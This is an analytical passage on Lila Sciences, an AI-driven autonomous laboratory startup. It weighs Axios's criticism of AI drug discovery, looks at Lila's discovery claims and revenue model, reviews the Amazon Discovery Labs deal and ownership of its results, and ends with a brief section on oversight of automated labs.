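### The Axios criticism

Axios' *Pro Rata* (2025), the newsletter that gave the $1.2 billion pre-money figure, opened its September 16 issue by arguing that the billions of dollars venture capitalists had put into AI drug discovery had "taken on the tint of fool's gold". It quoted a Financial Times report that AI companies had already had longer than the ten years it takes, on average, to discover and develop a medicine. Few of their candidates were in late-stage trials, regulators had approved none, and many of the initial studies had flopped.

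The lack of approvals is weaker evidence against AI drug companies than it sounds. A drug takes ten years on average from the start of work to approval, so a company that started in 2020 would not be due an approval until about 2030. A first approval would also do little to vindicate the field, because AI companies had promised to reduce the industry's failure rate, and measuring that takes many drugs. The failed studies are stronger evidence against the field because those drugs had already been tested.

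What counts as a discovery by AI also matters. In 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used AI to search the scientific literature and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. US regulators approved it for that purpose in 2022, but this was a new use for an old drug. Even the well-funded Isomorphic Labs had not yet tested a new molecule in people by November 2026.

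Von Maltzahn blamed the poor record on many of these companies having used AI to search decades of existing research, expecting to find valuable discoveries there. He told Axios that models trained on "data of the past" are limited, and that Lila was building "a means to go west", by which he meant new experiments.

This is partly right. Old data can produce new knowledge, as baricitinib shows, and AlphaFold learned to predict unknown protein structures from published ones. But AlphaFold had decades of careful measurements to learn from, all of the same kind. Most questions in chemistry and biology have no such collection, so someone has to run the experiments.

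Axios connected Lila's plan with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, and chess and Go were among his examples. A Go program can play itself millions of times, and each game takes little computing. Lila's experiments use chemicals, robots and time, and they don't get cheaper just because computer chips do. So the essay supports Lila's plan only if automation makes experiments very cheap, which was still an open question when Lila raised the money.

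Better experiments also don't guarantee approved drugs. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, often because they don't work well enough in people or turn out to be unsafe. Experiments on molecules and cells can help a company choose better candidates, but they can't replace a trial. Lila does not plan to run trials itself, so it would learn from those failures only if its partners shared the results.

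Axios then pointed out that Flagship is itself among the firms that have put big money into AI drug discovery. Lila replied that its strategy complemented those efforts and did not contradict them, which Axios found "not entirely convincing".

Lila's reply makes commercial sense, because the company wants biotech customers and Flagship's companies could be among them. It answers the argument less well, because if the older approach is a dead end, some of Flagship's money is presumably invested in it. But the older approach was not all literature-mining, since Flagship's Generate:Biomedicines was already combining AI with automated experiments. A firm that creates several companies a year will also end up backing ideas that conflict. That is a reason to discount Flagship's enthusiasm for any one of them, but it doesn't show that Lila is wrong.

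More importantly, the criticism applies to only part of the company. Chemistry and materials science mostly don't involve clinical trials, and Lila's largest customer agreement since then, among those with public prices, has been for materials.

### What became of Lila's claims?

Reuters and Fierce Biotech both reported that Lila's platform had made thousands of discoveries, attributing the claim to the company. The number means little without a definition of "discovery". In March 2025 Lila had already claimed hundreds of new antibodies, peptides and other binders. If every molecule that binds to its target counts, a laboratory could reach thousands without finding anything that a patient or a factory could use.

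Fierce Biotech ended its October 2025 article on the second close by noting that Lila had not publicly released any data to support its claims about language models, genetic medicines and binders.

Eleven months later, *The convergent laboratory* (2026), a paper on AI and quantum computing in chemistry, said Lila's system had produced mRNA therapies better than "existing commercial candidates" and better catalysts for making hydrogen. Lila gave much the same examples at its launch, and the passage includes no measurements, so it does not confirm the claims. The quantum-dot test that Nvidia publicized in November 2026 did include a score, but for a model's recipes rather than a new material.

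In a September 2025 announcement, von Maltzahn claimed hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments, a figure that Reuters and Fierce Biotech left out. The claim is easy to believe if each sample counts as an experiment, because laboratory robots use plastic plates that hold many samples at once, commonly 384. At that size, 300,000 experiments would fill about 780 plates, and a laboratory that ran three plates a day would finish them in under nine months. If an experiment means a full cycle in which the AI proposes a hypothesis, tests it and revises it, 300,000 would be extraordinary.

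Lila did not name the interested customers it mentioned to Reuters. In an undated customer profile, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, quoted von Maltzahn as saying that Lila was "establishing relationships" with some of the world's most important research companies, which could mean anything from a signed contract to a few meetings. Amazon itself became a customer in December 2026, so the interest in Lila's laboratories was real in at least one case.

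### How Lila plans to make money

Von Maltzahn told Reuters that Lila plans to leave clinical trials and the scaling up of energy technology to other companies. Lila therefore has to earn its money from the research that comes before those stages.

Sacra describes two ways for Lila to make money. In a service called Catalyst, customers pay to use Lila's software and laboratories when they need them, instead of building their own. In another, called Creation, Lila runs the whole search and sometimes gets a share of the result. Sacra thinks Creation customers probably also pay a fee for the program, and more when Lila reaches agreed milestones.

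Suppose Lila finds a promising drug molecule for a partner, which then spends years on trials. Lila keeps its fees even if the drug fails. If the drug succeeds and sells $1 billion a year, a 3% share of sales would bring Lila another $30 million a year, perhaps a decade after the discovery. With fees alone, Lila is a contract laboratory with unusually good software, which could be a decent business. To justify the much higher valuations under discussion in 2026, it would probably need to own part of what it finds or do an enormous amount of contract work.

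### The Amazon agreement

Amazon announced Amazon Discovery Labs, its program of up to $100 million with Lila, on December 1, 2026, at AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas. According to Newsroom America, Amazon's researchers will start by looking for four things:

- a less energy-hungry way to cool data centers;
- fuels for planes and heavy vehicles that emit less carbon;
- packaging coatings that seal when heated;
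- a remedy for the small material defects that make quantum computers go wrong.

Amazon will count a material as a discovery only if it works outside the laboratory. A coolant, for example, has to stay stable at the scale of a full data center. Many materials pass a laboratory test but then cost too much, wear out quickly or prove impossible to make in quantity. This standard is much stricter than the one behind "thousands of discoveries", and it is a good one for judging Lila. Amazon has not said when it expects the first results.

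Amazon seems to be paying Lila for a service, not buying shares, so the money doesn't belong in Lila's funding total. A one-paragraph newswire item on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney describes the deal this way in its title, *Amazon Will Pay AI Start-up Lila Sciences up to $100 Million to Use Its Platform* (2026). Some headlines called the deal an investment, among them Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon investit 100 M$ dans les laboratoires autonomes et étend son offre* (2026). Le Monde Informatique also makes the sensible point that the sum doesn't measure scientific results, and that the program still has to produce discoveries that others can reproduce and that make economic sense.

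Amazon has ties to Lila beyond being a customer. AWS is Lila's main cloud provider, so some of what Amazon pays Lila may come back as payment for computing. AWS had also made an agreement with Flagship, and Amazon's announcement of it, *Flagship Pioneering and AWS Announce Collaboration to Accelerate Drug Discovery*, named Lila as an earlier successful collaboration. AWS also wants to offer Lila's technology to drugmakers and to chemical, energy and materials companies, starting in the second half of 2027. Still, $100 million is a lot to spend to please a cloud customer, and Amazon has an obvious use for a better coolant.

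Reports differ slightly on who will own the results. Faisal, citing Reuters, writes that Amazon will own the discoveries "through a perpetual licence". The Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *Amazon Bets $100 Million on AI Materials Labs* (2026), reports that an AWS executive said all discoveries and intellectual property from the program will belong to Amazon.

If Amazon owns a new coolant, it can keep the coolant from Microsoft or charge Microsoft for it. If Amazon only has a license, the coolant's owner could sell it to Microsoft too, unless the license is exclusive. According to both reports, Amazon has lasting control over its own use of the discoveries, so Lila should probably not expect much from them beyond its fees. It is unsettled whether Lila keeps any rights.

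The data may matter more to Lila than the coolant. A search for one good coolant could produce thousands of measurements of bad ones, and Lila's theory is that such measurements improve its models. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reports, in *Amazon Invests $100 Million to Speed Up Materials Discovery with AI and Robots* (2026), that data from the experiments will go into a central knowledge base for use on other scientific problems. It does not make clear whether the knowledge base is Amazon's or Lila's. If Lila may train on the data, it could give up every material and still benefit from the agreement. If not, the agreement brings in money but does little to improve the models.

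Lila will face the same question with other customers. Le Monde Informatique notes that AWS will have to keep each company's research data separate, because the work may involve confidential materials or processes. A drugmaker that insists on secrecy may not want Lila's models to learn from its experiments. Lila could then fill its laboratories with paying customers but be unable to train its models on much of the data.

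### Safety and oversight

None of the articles on the rounds in Reuters, Axios, pharmaphorum or Fierce Biotech discusses the safety of automated laboratories or who supervises them, which is not very surprising in short pieces about money. But Lila was raising the money to build more laboratories in which AI chooses what to make and robots make it, including proteins and genetic medicines. A reporter could have asked whether anyone checks a design for hazards before the robots start, and who can stop an experiment.

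*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a two-year roadmap for the field, lists Lila's $235 million announcement among its references, along with a review of policy on self-driving laboratories and a US government project on standards for them. Scientists at Lila were still supervising the machines in December 2025, according to Nangia's profile. That is some reassurance, although Lila's stated aim is to build laboratories that need less supervision.
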